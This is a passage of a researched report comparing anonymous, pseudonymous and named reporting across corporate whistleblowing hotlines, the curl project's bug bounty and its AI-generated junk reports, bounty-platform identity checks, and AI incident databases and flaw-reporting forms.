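The verdicts may also be wrong. If investigators assume that an anonymous complaint is malicious, they may spend less time on it, find less, and close it as unsubstantiated. Hotline records can't rule this out, because the substantiation rate depends on the investigators' judgement. NAVEX found that named and anonymous cases differed by only a few days in how long they took to close, but this doesn't show that they got equal attention, because a case can stay open for a month without anyone working on it.

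Experiments can separate the quality of a report from its treatment by giving different investigators the same accusation with and without a name. One experiment that appeared to do this is now unusable. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, published online in 2010, James Hunton and Jacob Rose described an experiment with 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts. Each member judged an allegation of false financial reporting by senior executives. The allegations varied in whether they were anonymous and whether they threatened the member's own reputation. According to the paper, members found anonymous allegations less credible and put fewer resources into investigating them.

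The journal retracted the paper in 2015. Its notice, *Retraction* (Hunton and Rose, 2015), states that Hunton generated the data and did not provide evidence of their validity when asked. His university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Rose told Retraction Watch, in *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), that he had asked for the retraction in July 2014, a day or two after he received the university's findings. The experiment is therefore not evidence that audit committees behave as the paper described, though they may well do so.

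*Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) provides better evidence. Rose is the same researcher, but Hunton was not an author. In the study, 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit evaluated reports of false accounting from either an anonymous or a named source. They rated the anonymous reports as significantly less credible.

Investigators may still pursue a report they find less credible. Guthrie and colleagues also varied whether the reported culprit had got around the company's controls or exploited serious weaknesses in them. Reports of the second kind reflected badly on the auditors, who found them less credible but assigned *more* resources to investigating them. Perhaps the auditors thought an unlikely accusation was still worth checking if ignoring it could have serious consequences.

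*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) describes an online experiment in which investigators read simulated messages from a whistleblower. When the whistleblower could only send a report, investigators found anonymous sources less credible than identified ones. When the two sides could exchange messages, the difference was not statistically significant. The investigators also allocated similar amounts to investigating anonymous and identified reports.

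These results suggest that part of the distrust comes from anonymous reporters' silence, and that they can overcome it by answering questions. The evidence about effort is weaker. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, and an imaginary budget doesn't have to be shared with an investigator's other cases. The National Whistleblower Center, which has a stake in the subject, also supported the study.

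Investigators seem to trust anonymous reports less, but neither of the two usable experiments shows that they put less work into investigating them. Weaker investigation may still account for some of the gap, particularly when a case is ambiguous and the investigator's first impression decides it.

### What second-hand reports reveal about verdicts

Substantiation rates can also depend on who reports and on what managers think of them. Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben, two accounting professors, obtained NAVEX data on more than 2 million reports to over 1,000 public US companies between 2004 and 2017. They found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than reports from people who had witnessed the problem themselves (*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019).

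Stubben and Welch's explanation is that people often make petty complaints on their own behalf but rarely make them for somebody else. Some first-hand witnesses with serious information also stay silent because they took part in the misconduct and fear punishment. Second-hand reports are therefore more likely to be serious, even though hearing about something doesn't make anyone a better witness than seeing it.

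A later study, *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024), found in experiments that managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest and assumed that people would pass along someone else's concern only if it was legitimate. Some of the difference between first-hand and second-hand reports may therefore come from how managers judge them. If managers can discount a report because of what they believe about an eyewitness's motives, they can do the same when the reporter won't give a name.

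The finding also suggests that the employee with the manager's message could tell a trusted colleague, who would then sign the report. The company would know the colleague's name and could ask questions through him instead of dealing with the employee directly. The colleague would need courage, and the company might still work out who had told him, but managers would have less reason to dismiss his report as a personal grievance.

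### How often anonymous tips catch fraud

Most complaints in hotline records are about ordinary workplace disputes. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, instead starts with 2,402 fraud cases from 143 countries and territories and traces how people discovered them. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% came from anonymous sources.

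Multiplying the two figures suggests that anonymous tips exposed about 6% of the frauds, slightly more than the 5% that companies found by examining documents. This is a useful contribution, but much smaller than the anonymous share of hotline reports might suggest.

NAVEX's clients received 29% of their accounting and auditing complaints anonymously, about twice ACFE's 14%. Part of the difference comes from the substantiation rates. If investigators confirmed 34% of anonymous accounting complaints and 50% of named ones, anonymous reports would make up about 22% of the confirmed cases. ACFE also counts tips given directly to a supervisor or colleague, who would normally know who was speaking. It may also count an anonymous tipster who was obviously an employee under employees rather than as anonymous.

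We can't tell from ACFE's figures how many anonymous tips are false, because its sample consists of frauds and so excludes tips that led nowhere. We also can't tell how many of the anonymous tipsters would have stayed silent if they had been required to give their names.

In ACFE's comparison, organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud and caught it after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. A hotline may well have helped, but a company that sets one up probably also has better auditors and stricter controls. The comparison also covers reporting channels as a whole, so it can't show what the anonymous option added.

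### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports from NAVEX's clients. Companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower. This runs counter to the worries managers sometimes have that anonymous reporting will encourage frivolous complaints, or that a large number of reports will make the company look bad.

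*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the study, which measured how actively each of more than 900 companies used its internal reporting system. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in total settlements. The study found no evidence that more people went to regulators at companies with busier hotlines.

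The most likely explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it becomes expensive. But well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The same earlier version found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, which is consistent with both explanations.

Stubben and Welch point out that some employees would not report without the option of anonymity, for instance when their supervisor is part of the problem. If so, anonymity increases the number of reports, which is associated with fewer lawsuits. But that result covers named and anonymous reports together, so it doesn't show that an extra anonymous report is as useful as an extra named one. They also had no access to reporters' written accounts, so they couldn't judge the quality of a complaint independently of the company's verdict.

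If an AI developer rewarded managers for keeping the number of complaints low, they might discourage their staff from reporting.

### Counting retaliation

The value of anonymity depends on how often employers punish people who sign their reports. Hotline data on retaliation may not measure this accurately. In 2025, retaliation complaints made up 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's database, or about 28,000. Investigators confirmed 16% of the retaliation complaints on which they reached a verdict, the lowest rate of any type of complaint.

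Neither figure measures how often named reporters suffer retaliation. The 1.2% is a share of all reports, including anonymous ones and complaints about pay or broken equipment. It leaves out people who were punished but resigned or chose not to use the hotline again. NAVEX warns that a low number of retaliation complaints does not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation.

The 16% figure has a different weakness, which is that the organisation accused of retaliation usually investigates the complaint itself and rarely admits that it dismissed someone for reporting. It can cite a poor performance review or a restructuring, and sometimes that will be the real reason. People gave their names in 69% of these complaints, a higher share than for harassment or discrimination. This makes sense, because someone whose employer has already punished them for reporting has less reason to stay anonymous.

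Beri and Baker's much higher range, 57 to 67%, comes from notable whistleblowers, whose cases often become notable because the employer retaliated, so it doesn't give the rate for ordinary complaints either.

A survey asking a broad sample of employees what happened after they reported something would give a better estimate of how often reporters face retaliation, but the result would still depend on how retaliation is defined. A survey that counts being left out of meetings will find much more retaliation than one that counts only dismissals, and both rely on the reporter's view of why it happened. The survey would also need to include people who had left the company, and to compare reporters with colleagues who saw similar problems but kept quiet. Without that comparison, a workplace where managers treat everyone harshly would look like one where they single out reporters.

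### Hospitals

Hospital reports often concern mistakes, near misses and faulty equipment rather than deliberate wrongdoing. The patient's chart or a machine's log may show what happened regardless of who reported it, but the hospital may still need to ask what a nurse was trying to do or why a label was confusing.

Health care is the second-largest industry in NAVEX's database, and NAVEX's figures suggest this difference. NAVEX files complaints about the quality of patient care in a broad category of miscellaneous business integrity reports. Only 14% of those reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 60%. Patient care is a small part of the category, so these are not hospital rates. Among health and safety reports from all industries, 30% were anonymous and investigators confirmed 64%. Discrimination complaints were more often anonymous (40%) and much less often confirmed (32%).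 People seem more willing to give their names when describing a hazard than when accusing a person, and hazards are easier to verify.

Hospital staff's preferences are less clear. The survey that asked nurses about "anonymous or confidential reporting" measured only what they thought would help, and people don't always do what they say they would. A nurse may support anonymity and still not report for lack of time to fill in a form. The radiation therapy team that refused anonymous reports can't resolve the question either, because it can't know which reports it missed.

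A hospital could compare anonymous and confidential reporting by allowing anonymous reports on some randomly chosen wards and requiring confidential ones on the others. It would need to count the faults it confirmed and fixed as well as the forms it received, and to check whether doctors and nurses responded differently. It should also have someone search a sample of patient charts for errors that nobody reported. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether a ward's reports had fallen because care had improved or because staff had stopped reporting.

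An AI developer could run a similar trial more cheaply, varying whether its reporting form asks for a name and comparing the faults reported through each version. The developer would learn much less about employees with evidence against their managers, because there are few of them and a single missing report could matter more than all the others.

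## Bug bounties: pseudonymous accounts and the flood of reports at curl

Many companies pay outsiders to find security flaws in their software. These payments, called bug bounties, rely on lasting pseudonyms, which hotlines rarely use. A researcher opens an account under a handle on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which host bounty programmes for companies and for open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). The researcher builds up a record under that handle over the years, and until recently did not have to prove their legal name before there was money to collect.

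In 2026 both platforms began requiring identity documents before researchers could submit to most of their paid programmes. AI tools had made it easy to write plausible but incorrect reports, and people whose accounts were penalised kept returning under new handles. By then, the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl had spent more than a year trying other remedies.

### What a handle can do

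A bounty report is normally private at first. The reporter and the programme's security team discuss it in a shared thread, so the team can ask questions without knowing the reporter's name. When the team closes the report, its verdict changes the reporter's score. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, an account starts with 100 points. It gains 7 when a team accepts a report, and loses 5 for a report closed as "not applicable" and 10 for spam. A bounty adds 10 to 50 more. Researchers with high scores get invitations to private programmes, and those whose scores fall can submit fewer reports.

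Losing points for spam reports gives an established researcher a good reason to be careful, but gives a newcomer little. Ten spam reports take a new account from 100 points to zero, the lowest possible score. Its owner can then open another account that starts at 100.

Programmes can also set a minimum for Signal, which HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* defines as a researcher's average reputation per report. Node.js, a widely used open-source project, did this after receiving more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set the minimum at 1.0 but let researchers with no record send a limited number of reports. The project ended this exception on 19 February 2026, and newcomers now have to contact its security staff through a chat service.

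How strict a minimum of 1.0 is depends on how teams close the reports they reject. If they mark every rejected report "not applicable", a researcher needs half of their reports accepted, because +7 and −5 average out at 1. If they mark the rejected ones "informative", which costs no points, about one accepted report in seven is enough. This helps to explain a side effect that Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, describes: reporters sometimes argue with the team to have a bad report closed as informative. (Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development.)

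Bug bounty programmes were receiving worthless reports long before AI chatbots. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, a post last edited in 2015, put the share of valid reports at 19% for the average programme on the platform and below 5% at Facebook.

### Passports before reports

HackerOne's *ID Verification* requires anyone submitting to a paid programme to first photograph a passport, identity card, residence permit or driving licence, and sometimes their own face. An outside company, Veriff, checks the documents, and researchers must repeat the process every 12 months. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), a progress report by HackerOne's head of operations, places the change between July and September 2026. HackerOne already checked the identity of anyone it paid, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. The new rule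 moves the check to before the first report, so it also covers people who never earn anything.

Bugcrowd introduced a similar rule in May 2026 for the bounty programmes it manages. Its *Verifying Your Identity* asks for a live selfie and a government document. Bugcrowd explained that many poor reports came from new or rotating accounts, and that some people ran several accounts to get around penalties. It also bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports and limits how many reports a low-performing account can have open at once.

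The organisation whose software is at fault still knows the researcher by a handle. HackerOne gives verified researchers a forwarding address, so programmes can write to them without seeing their real email. A researcher can therefore be pseudonymous to the software's maker while the platform knows their name and keeps it confidential. This resembles the arrangement that did best in the invented regulator example, where the recipient required a name and kept it from the company. An AI developer that runs a paid programme on HackerOne gets the same arrangement, whatever its own form asks for.

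Verifying researchers' identities mainly lets platforms limit each person to one account. HackerOne verifies only one profile for each researcher, which should make a ban much harder to escape. A platform could enforce a ban without knowing a researcher's name, as long as it can tell that the researcher isn't someone it has banned, and there may be ways to do that without a passport.

The identity check also excludes some researchers. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose documents Veriff doesn't support, and using a VPN, which hides a user's location, can get an application rejected. Researchers under 18 have to ask for another arrangement. Those who fear a lawsuit have another reason to hesitate, since a court could presumably order HackerOne to reveal who owns a handle.

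### Federal agencies must accept reports without names

Neither platform requires identity documents for vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports without offering a bounty. The US government has gone further and required its own agencies to let people report anonymously. In September 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires civilian executive branch agencies to publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws in their internet-accessible systems (CISA, 2020).

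CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* says that agencies must accept anonymous reports and must not require personal information. They may invite reporters to leave contact details. If a reporter does, the agency promises to acknowledge the report within three business days and not to share the reporter's name without permission. Under the template, the agency also promises not to pursue legal action over research that makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. A researcher who doubts that promise can still report a flaw without giving contact details.

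Anonymous reporting suits flaws that an agency can check for itself, such as a web page that exposes other people's tax records. The agency also offers no bounty that would attract people who are guessing. The template includes a request not to send many poor reports, but an agency would struggle to enforce it against people it can't identify.

### Twenty reports for one real flaw

curl is part of phones, cars, televisions and a great deal of other software. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. The project ran a bounty through HackerOne from April 2019 to the end of January 2026, and it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, or about $1,150 each. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk that Stenberg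 gave that February.

For most of those years, somewhat more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to more than 20.

According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), three or four of the curl security team's seven members read each report, and each spends between half an hour and three hours on it. Assuming three people spend an hour each per report, finding one real flaw used to take about 20 hours of reading and took more than 60 in 2025. A vulnerability in software this widespread may be worth 60 hours of work, but the benefit goes to curl's users, while the hours come from a handful of maintainers, some of whom may have only three hours a week for the project. In the first section's model, the recipient both gets the value of a report and does the work of reading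 it. Here the two are largely separate, so a volunteer team can run out of time long before the reports stop being worth reading.

By July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were obvious "AI slop", Stenberg's term for plausible nonsense written by a chatbot. Removing them would have raised the share of reports confirmed only from 5% to about 6%. The rest of the decline in that share came from reports that were bad or whose submitters hid their use of AI better.

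Some of the fake reports were elaborate. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, but it named a function that did not exist and included invented output from a debugging tool. Another, from December 2023, came from an account with a decent reputation score. Stenberg read the relevant code three times and found nothing wrong. When he asked the reporter to explain, the answers contained more inventions. Asking follow-up questions doesn't help much if the reporter passes them to a chatbot.

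### The remedies curl tried

The project added a question to its form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to Brockmeier, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used it. Honest answers wouldn't have helped much in judging a report's quality anyway, since some people used AI only to improve their English, and others used it to find real bugs.

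Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Stenberg also thought there were too many such people for individual bans to matter. Lowering their reputation scores had the same weakness, and only people who already had a record on the platform worried about it.

Public ridicule worked a little better, putting off some people but not stopping the reports. The curl project publishes every report after dealing with it, including the bad ones, and Stenberg kept a public list of the worst. Shame probably works best on researchers who use a recognisable name or care about their handle, and they were already less likely to send junk.

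At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bug bounties. AMR (2026), writing on Bugcrowd's blog, counted 20 reports in the first 21 days of that month, none of them real. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. He was a little more hopeful in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February (Stenberg, 2026), where he noted that submissions had gone down, though some slop had already reached the new inbox. By the time he announced the project's next move, submissions had dropped substantially.

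It is hard to know how much of this drop came from ending the payments, because curl moved from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, on the same day. People looking for bounties may not have known where to send their reports. According to The Stack, HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, thinks a project can limit AI-generated reports without giving up its bounty. He conceded that this may be harder for open-source projects, because of their open principles and limited resources.

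The move to GitHub lasted a month. Stenberg's team found that it couldn't publish rejected reports there, label junk reports, block a user from within a report or write notes hidden from the reporter. Without these tools for imposing consequences on an account, the team had less control over its pseudonymous reporters than before. On 1 March 2026 curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

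### Fees and account ages

People repeatedly suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report and refund it if the report was valid. Stenberg objected that taking payments from many countries is complicated, and that disputes and refunds would create more work. He also thought a fee would keep out some people with real findings and would be a hostile thing for an open project to do. He didn't rule it out for the future.

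A small deposit might also have deterred fewer people than its supporters expected. Suppose curl had asked for $10, refundable for a valid report, while still paying at least $500 for a vulnerability. Reporters with more than about a 2% chance of being right would make money on average, ignoring the value of their time. Stenberg thought many of the people sending junk sincerely believed they were helping. Someone who trusts a chatbot's claim to have found a critical flaw will put the chance far above 2% and pay the deposit. Without a bounty, the deposit might deter even careful volunteers, because they would be risking $10 with no money to gain.

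Stenberg preferred limits tied to the account. The features he wants in a reporting system include a cap on how many reports one account can send and a minimum account age. He also expects projects will eventually need to share information about how reporters have behaved. The age requirement would at least stop a banned user from returning the next day with a new account, and nobody would have to prove their identity. But a patient sender could open ten accounts and wait until they were old enough, and someone who opened an account to report their first serious flaw would be delayed.

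### Better reports, and too many of them

In the spring of 2026, junk reports almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed was back to 15 or 16%, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them now involved AI. Within a couple of months, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024.

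The table converts his comparisons into rough weekly figures, again assuming three hours of reading for each report.

| Period | Reports a week | Confirmed share | Reports read per real flaw | Reading time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 1.6 | about 15% | about 7 | 5 hours |
| 2025 | about 3.5 | below 5% | over 20 | 11 hours |
| Mid-2026 | over 7 | about 15% | about 7 | over 21 hours |

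The team was wasting less effort per real flaw than in 2025, but it had about twice as much to read. Real flaws also take longer to deal with than fake ones, because someone has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. The bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years.

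Many of the reports that didn't describe vulnerabilities were useful too. Earlier in 2026, about 43% identified an ordinary bug, compared with 19% of the 415 reports curl received in the bounty's first years. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg rejects the advice in his title because the reports are now mostly accurate and ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed.

The exhausted maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of only one person who had ignored the pause and emailed him a report, and he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

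The pause didn't solve the problem. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 flaws, one of them serious. From 26 October the project asked people to report minor and medium flaws openly on GitHub, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* how outsiders can comment on each case. The project still handles the more serious flaws in private because attackers can also read the public reports.

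Requiring names would have done little to reduce this workload. The team would still have had a report to read every day, and most reports were now worth reading. Stenberg wrote that autumn that many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms, and that the team doesn't know their age, employer or continent. He added that none of this matters. He asks for a short explanation written by a human, a program that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a fix.

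The curl team has to judge each report even when it knows who sent it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities reported in November by an Anthropic service that curl had asked to join, which scans open-source code. The maintainers had to examine all 45 reports and confirmed five, or 11%, which was below the year's average. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one included a proposed fix that would have created the reported vulnerability. The team had recently become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't fully comparable with earlier figures.

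### What made the difference

The simplest explanation for the recovery is that AI tools improved. When someone asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rules for reporters at the same time.

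Still, curl ended its bounty, left HackerOne and came back, all within two months, while more capable AI models were appearing. Removing the money may have driven away people who were guessing, which would have raised the share of reports that were confirmed even if nobody's tools had improved. It seems clear that identity checks didn't cause the recovery, because it began months before HackerOne's new rule, and that rule doesn't apply to programmes without a bounty.

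The causes of the original flood are less certain. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, over the four quarters before curl's bounty closed. Their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Those projects also offered bounties to people with pseudonymous accounts, so money and pseudonymity can't be the whole explanation. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of it, but says he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

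The contrast may also have been fading by the end of that period. Node.js described a growing number of poor reports over the years, and a holiday surge that led to its Signal rule. Projects that don't pay bounties can also be flooded. At Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said their project had never paid for reports and had seen a 600% increase.

Lee dates the turning point at HackerOne to February 2026 and describes January's submissions as still "human-only". That can't be right for curl, which had been receiving chatbot-written reports since 2023. It may be roughly right for the platform as a whole, where the big increase in volume came later.

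### Do identity checks reduce junk?

HackerOne's own figures aren't yet enough to answer this. It introduced the check in its busiest quarter ever, which had 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than the previous quarter. Lee says the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving. But over the same months, HackerOne hired more people to sort reports and expanded its use of AI agents that close the clear-cut ones. These agents now process nearly half of all reports. Any of these changes could account for some of the improvement.

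The platform could get closer to an answer by comparing the share of valid reports, before and after the rule, in its paid programmes, which require the check, and its unpaid ones, which don't. It would need to watch for people who moved their junk reports from one to the other. It would also help to know how many researchers with good records failed the check or never attempted it, since the share of valid reports could rise even as the paid programmes lost these researchers.

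South Korea tried compulsory identification on a much larger scale, though for website comments rather than security reports. From 2007 the law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users could still appear under a handle, so the public often knew as little about them as a software company knows about a bounty researcher. The country's communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, a web portal and a social network run by the same company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012 because it saw no clear reduction in illegal posts and was concerned about free expression and the risk of leaks.

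The Korean result doesn't show that identity checks will fail on bounty platforms. Comparing comments before and after the law can't separate the law's effect from other changes, and people who insult strangers in an argument may not think about who could trace them. Someone running ten accounts for money has more to lose from a rule that allows only one. The risk of a leak applies more directly to bounty platforms. A data theft from a platform or its verification company would probably affect far fewer than 35 million people, but it could expose the legal names of researchers who used pseudonyms to avoid being sued.

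## AI incident databases and flaw-reporting forms: who must give a name

Bug bounty platforms began checking passports because false reports were taking up too much of experts' time. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI failures, takes reports from anyone and doesn't require a name. It can do so because it asks for a published source, such as a news story or a court filing, which an editor can check without knowing who sent the report. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the database. Its executive director, Sean McGregor, wrote in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that the database held 6,173 reports in May 2026.

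### From a link to a published record

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the medicines chatbot told a parent to give double the correct dose, and that the child fell ill. A reader sends the story to the AIID. The full submission form has fields for the article's address, title, author, publication date and complete text, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The reader also marks the article as describing an incident or an "issue", the database's word for a hazard that hasn't yet led to a specific harmful event.

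An editor then searches for an existing record of the same event. In the AIID, a "report" is a source document, and one incident can have many. If a second newspaper covers the story, or the parents sue, the editor adds the new documents to the same incident. If the event is new, the editor checks five things before creating a record:

- The source describes a specific event.
- It identifies an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown.
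- The system helped to cause the harm.
- Somebody suffered harm, or nearly did.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

The third test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors then write a title and a short description, using words like "reportedly" for claims that nobody has established. They record public allegations in the database without ruling on whether they are true.

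Atherton and McGregor also rank the sources. Editors should prefer official documents such as court filings and recall notices, followed by independent reporting that is open about its sources. A first-hand social media post comes last, and editors should use one only when it is the sole direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

### What happens to the submitter's name

A reader who submits a newspaper story to the AI Incident Database can give a name or enter "Anonymous". According to its *Privacy Policy*, the site collects names from people who choose to provide them and shows those names on a public leaderboard. Its *Apps and Summaries* also lists a calendar of submissions by day and submitter. People who give their names therefore get credit, but anyone can see when they submitted reports.

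Someone who leaves out their name may still be traceable, because the site automatically logs each visitor's IP address (a number that an internet provider can often match to a customer), browser and time of visit. Its operator may disclose personal information if the law requires it. This matters far more to an employee who uses the office network to send a link to her own anonymous post than to someone forwarding a newspaper article.

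An unsigned record seems to be as useful as a signed one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. Its reference list gives the author of that database record as "Anonymous" and credits other records to what appear to be their submitters' names, but the paper treats both kinds the same way.

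This is because somebody else has usually vouched for the claim already, such as a newspaper's reporter and editor or the plaintiff in a lawsuit. A reader with doubts can examine the article or ask its author, and a company that objects to a false story can complain to the publisher. The person who sent the link can't add much to this.

Most submitters probably collect other people's accounts rather than describe events they saw. Paeth and colleagues thank 96 submitters by name, and the database then held more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites. Even if anonymous submitters had supplied half of those reports, the named ones would have averaged about 17 each, and few people witness that many AI failures.

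### Failures that nobody has published

The employee who found the manager's message about the chatbot has an internal test log but no link to submit. She could take the log to a journalist, or post part of it online from a new account. But the editors rank anonymous posts last among sources, and Atherton and McGregor advise against screenshots whose origin editors can't trace. Even if the AIID accepted the post, submitting the link anonymously wouldn't protect her, because her job would have been at risk from the moment she published it.

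The contracted red-teamer has a similar problem if her contract forbids publication. The outside researcher can publish his findings, but the AIID would probably record them as an issue, because its editors don't normally count errors that occur only in testing as incidents.

The case of the parent who checked the bottle is harder to classify. Editors count an event as near harm when something outside the system prevents an injury, such as when a bank employee stops a transfer to a scammer who used a cloned voice. They usually don't count a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on. The parent's case resembles both, and she would also need to publish an account of it or persuade a newspaper to.

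If a newspaper did name her, AIID editors would have some discretion to protect her. Atherton and McGregor tell them to describe private victims by group, such as "elderly scam victims", unless the name helps readers understand the event. This keeps the name out of the summary, but editors are also supposed to preserve the article's full text, which may still contain it.

As a result, the database records failures that become public better than those a company keeps to itself. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that it may underrepresent harms inside private organisations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that reporting based on public data also leaves out sensitive records, such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history, that could help explain a failure.

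Inside information would settle some questions that newspaper reporting can't, including whether the company knew about the dosing error before launch. But it wouldn't settle everything. Paeth and colleagues note that a developer's own logs may be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed.

In slides for a US government workshop, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggested learning from aviation and other high-stakes industries. It saw an opportunity for central, mandatory reporting systems that also allow first-hand or anonymised accounts. Unlike the AIID, such a system would have no published article to check, so its staff would have to investigate reports themselves. An unknown reporter who never replied would therefore hinder them much more than it would the AIID.

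### Three forms out of twelve

The AIID is unusual in making names optional. In their FLARE-AI survey, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymity. The table gives their findings, with the number of fields a reporter had to complete.

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Anonymity allowed | Required fields |
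|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | 6–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 4 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | No | 18–20 |
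| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | 15 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | 6 |
| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | No | 9 |
| AI Incident Database | All three | Yes | 7 |
| AIAAIC | All three | No | 9 |
| OECD | All three | No | 7 |

CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers coordinate the disclosure of security flaws. AVID and AIAAIC run public collections of AI failures. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has published a common framework for reports. Some countries, such as the Netherlands, use it to share information internally, but it isn't yet a form that the public can use. This leaves 11 of the 12 systems open to individual reporters.

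None of the three anonymous options in the table suits the chatbot employee. Anthropic's form covers only Anthropic's systems, and both that form and CERT/CC's are for vulnerabilities, which in practice usually means security weaknesses. A chatbot that confuses pounds with kilograms is dangerous, but the error isn't a security weakness because no attacker is involved. The AIID accepts failures of every kind but requires a public source. None of these 12 systems therefore lets someone submit unpublished evidence of an ordinary safety failure without giving a name.

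An anonymous report can still be detailed. CERT/CC lets reporters withhold their names but requires 13 answers, more than twice as many as AVID, which doesn't allow anonymity.

Longpre and colleagues define the anonymity test as whether the process "permits anonymous submission without disclosing identity". A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a system that identifies researchers only by a handle from one that requires a legal name, if neither accepts anonymous reports. It also doesn't show who will see a reporter's name.

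AIAAIC takes confidential reports. Its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires an email address and a "(real) first and last name", and AIAAIC promises to handle reports "in strict confidence". The form also requires links to trusted coverage, which is much the same evidence that the AIID accepts without a name. Requiring a name may help AIAAIC's reviewers ask questions or deter pranksters, but the AIID's experience suggests that they could manage without it.

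The survey team examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some may have changed since. The AIID still accepts anonymous submissions. AIAAIC's form had the same number of required fields in November 2025 as in the survey. HackerOne's new identity check shouldn't affect Anthropic's form if that form belongs to a disclosure programme that pays no bounties. OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd pays bounties, so Bugcrowd's May 2026 identity rule has probably made it stricter about identity. People who depend on anonymity can check the current form before submitting.

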